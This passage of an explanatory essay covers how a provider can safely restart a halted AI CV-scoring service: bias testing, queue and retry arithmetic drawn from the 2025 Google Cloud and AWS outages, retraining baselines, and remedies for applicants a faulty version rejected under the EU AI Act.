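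The provider should test the restored version for bias before it scores any real applicants. It can give the system pairs of CVs that are identical except for a career break and measure the difference in score. If that difference typically varies by about a point from pair to pair, the provider can estimate the average to within about 0.1 points using 400 pairs. Scoring these 800 CVs takes the service a little over two minutes. The test covers only the traits the provider thought to vary, so it still has to compare groups of real applicants for weeks after the restart.

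### The queue after a halt

A two-hour halt at peak load leaves 36,000 applications waiting. If the service can score 6 a second and new ones arrive at 5 a second, its spare capacity is one a second, and the queue takes 10 hours to clear. The clearing time is the queue length divided by the spare capacity, so it depends heavily on the time of day. On a quiet night, the same queue would clear in under two hours.

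A staged restart makes the queue longer. During the 3 hours 20 minutes of the 5% stage, another 57,000 applications arrive that the service doesn't score. Unless recruiters or an older version handle them, the queue reaches 93,000 and takes more than a day to clear at peak load. The provider therefore needs another way to handle most applications until the last stage. It should also remove applications that recruiters have already decided before the service scores them again.

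Automatic retries can overload a service that already has a queue. If the employers' systems resend each of the 36,000 waiting applications once a minute, the gateway receives 600 requests a second, a hundred times what the service can process. The instances may then use their capacity on requests that have already timed out on the sender's side.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

Google fixed the original fault in this outage fairly quickly, but the restart caused a second problem. Ventrata, one of the affected customers, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

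The outage began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's usage limits. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of check. It released the code region by region, but the part with the bug ran only when a certain policy change arrived. None arrived during the rollout, so the gradual release did not test the faulty code. A staged restart can miss a fault in the same way if the input that triggers it does not occur during the restart.

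At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the regional databases. Google copies such policies worldwide within seconds. Service Control couldn't handle the blank fields, so it crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. They had given the new code a "red button", a switch that turns off only that part. It was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the problem started and was fully rolled out within 40. Even with a purpose-built switch, carrying out the stop took much longer than finding the cause. At its peak rate, the CV service would handle 9,000 applications in the 30 minutes between identifying the cause and completing the rollout.

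Smaller regions began to recover first. In some larger ones, such as us-central1 in Iowa, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded a database table they all needed. Google calls this a "herd effect" and says the program lacked randomised exponential backoff, which makes each copy wait longer, by a partly random amount, after every failed attempt. Engineers limited how fast new copies could start and sent some traffic to databases that serve several regions. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes, and some Google products took longer.

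Customers had little information to plan with. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers' own monitoring failed because it ran on Google Cloud. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* describes one company that had to keep waiting after Google had restored every other region, because its main region was us-central1. The CV provider should host its status page with a different company from the one that hosts its service, and keep the employers' phone numbers somewhere it can reach during a halt.

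Google froze changes to Service Control immediately after the recovery. It also promised to spread global data in steps, to put new code behind flags that are off by default, and to check that all its systems use random backoff.

Another of Google's remedies is to make Service Control "fail open", which means that requests go through if a check breaks. That makes sense for a usage limit, but it would be wrong for the CV service's lease check or safety filters, because the service would score applications just when nobody could stop it or catch its mistakes. For a high-risk system, an error message is usually better than an unchecked result. In February 2026, a faulty settings change disrupted the safety filtering service behind all of Google's Gemini models, and customers got error messages for up to two hours.

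### Letting the work back in

The overload in Iowa was probably hard to foresee. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests, explicitly as a guess, that such behaviour is difficult to test because a system rarely runs in the state that triggers it. The AWS outage four months later supports this guess.

AWS manages its physical servers through leases, much like those in the CV service's stop. While the database was unreachable, many leases expired. Servers already running customers' programs carried on, but AWS couldn't start anything new on a server without a lease. When the database came back at 2:25 am, the management software tried to renew all the leases together. This took so long that the attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am, engineers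 limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 am, three hours after the database came back.

The CV service could collapse in the same way. Suppose each instance has to load 140 GB of model weights, and the storage system delivers 10 GB a second in total. If all 60 instances start together, each needs 14 minutes. If the control plane restarts any instance that isn't ready after 10 minutes, none finishes. If the instances start in groups of ten, one group after another, each group loads in 2 minutes 20 seconds, and the last still finishes after 14 minutes. A random delay before each start spreads the load less evenly but doesn't need a coordinator.

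Random delays also help with retries. If the employers' software doubles its wait after each failure, up to an hour, and adds a random amount, the 36,000 waiting applications eventually produce about 10 requests a second instead of 600. That is still more than the service can handle, so the gateway also needs an admission limit. It could accept 4 applications a second at first, then 5, then 6, and give the rest a time to try again. After its outage, AWS relaxed such limits gradually over about two and a half hours, and it plans to base them on the length of the queue.

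With a fixed limit, the provider has to decide which applications to process first. If the service processes them in order of arrival, someone who applies just after a full restart waits 1 hour 40 minutes behind the 36,000 already queued. If 2,000 of the queued applications are for jobs that close at midnight, using all the spare capacity for these clears them in 33 minutes. The provider should take closing dates from the job advertisements rather than ask employers, who would all call their own applications urgent.

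AWS put requests whose senders were waiting for an immediate answer ahead of background work. During the London outage, Google's engineers set priorities partly by contract, favouring customers who had reserved capacity. This is defensible when a cloud company rents out machines. For hiring, the deadline is a better guide, because applicants have no say in which contract an employer buys.

The provider should also expect more false alarms during the surge. At AWS, a health-checking system put new machines into service before their network settings had arrived, marked them as faulty and removed working capacity. Engineers had to turn off the automatic removal for several hours. In the CV service, a backlog full of applications from one employer's campaign might look like a sudden jump in rejections. The provider still shouldn't switch off a monitor that protects applicants. It is safer to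 hold automatic rejections until the queue has cleared, which is what an alarm would have required anyway.

### Restarting the learning

The provider should restart learning last. The 3,000 applications are evidence about one version, so a nightly update in the middle of a stage would mean starting the count again. Also, if serving and learning resumed together and the fault returned, the provider couldn't tell whether the restored version or the new training had caused it.

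When the service has run at full load for about a week, the provider can resume training, leaving out the data that the faulty versions influenced. Someone should first check the remaining data for distorted decisions. If 300 randomly chosen training records contain none, the provider can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are distorted. Checking 300 records takes ten hours at two minutes each. The check works only if the reviewer can recognise a distorted decision, for instance from the version label or by reading the CV without its score.

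The monitors also need a new baseline, a record of normal behaviour. If a monitor compares today's scores with the previous month's, and the model marked down career breaks for most of that month, a fair version will look abnormal. The provider should rebuild the baseline from the period since the restart and from tests on fixed CVs. The new baseline should be used only to detect sudden changes. The limits in the change plan should still refer to version 1, because otherwise the provider could change them after each incident.

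The provider can then train new versions without releasing them and compare each one with the version in service. After a few good results, a person could approve one release a week for a month, and nightly releases could follow. The Machinery Regulation similarly restricts machines that learn. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules during learning if that could create a hazard.

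Writing to persistent memory should also resume carefully. If an employer repeated a preference several times during the freeze, the service might otherwise store each request as a separate note.

### People the faulty version already scored

None of this helps the people versions 194 to 212 have already rejected. If the service scores an average of 150,000 applications a day, it scores 2.85 million over 19 days, and a fault that wrongly rejects 3% of them affects 85,500 people.

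The provider can use the version label on each score to list everyone involved, if the logs and CVs still exist. The list should begin before version 194 if the fault may have appeared and disappeared earlier. At 6 applications a second, the service has enough spare capacity to rescore all 2.85 million in about eight days, but people waiting for a first score should take priority.

The new scores should only determine which CVs a person reads, because some applicants close to the cut-off will get a different result by chance and the restored version also makes errors. If the new scores are used to select the 85,500, each employer has about 214 CVs to read, or seven hours of work. The recruiter should not see the old or the new score.

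The provider has to rebuild the ranking for each vacancy, because rejections alone do not show all the harm. If a recruiter read only the first 20 CVs, an applicant whom the faulty version ranked 30th instead of fifth was passed over, perhaps without ever receiving a formal rejection. Other applicants got interviews or jobs because of the fault. Taking these away would punish people who did nothing wrong, so it is better to offer additional interviews than to reverse the whole process.

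The employer should first deal with vacancies that are still open. If someone else already has the job, the employer can offer the applicant an interview for the next similar one.

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider that corrects, disables or recalls a non-compliant system must inform its deployers, but the article does not expressly require anyone to review the system's past results. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, might require a review. A notice that reads "we have corrected a scoring problem" might satisfy Article 20 but would be useless to a recruiter. The employer needs the application numbers, the dates, a description of the fault and a deadline for checking the open vacancies.

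Applicants have some rights against the employer. Article 26(11), as reproduced by the compliance software company Blue Note Logic, requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system from Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. It doesn't mention telling them later that the system was faulty. Employees who apply for internal promotion may be slightly better placed, because paragraph 7 on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires an employer to inform workers' representatives before using such a system at work, and those representatives are likely to ask questions after a halt.

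Article 86 lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A job rejection would often qualify. An honest explanation would presumably have to mention a known fault, which the employer can do only if the provider has said which applications the fault affected.

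This right depends on the applicant asking, and most people who receive a standard rejection have no reason to suspect an error. Employers should therefore write unprompted to everyone whose result changes. The provider usually can't do this itself, because it handles the applicants' data on the employers' behalf, but it can draft the letter and pay for the extra reading. Anthropic compensated Claude Code users after the tool's faults by resetting usage limits for all its subscribers. But a refund from the CV provider would go to the employers, not the rejected applicants.
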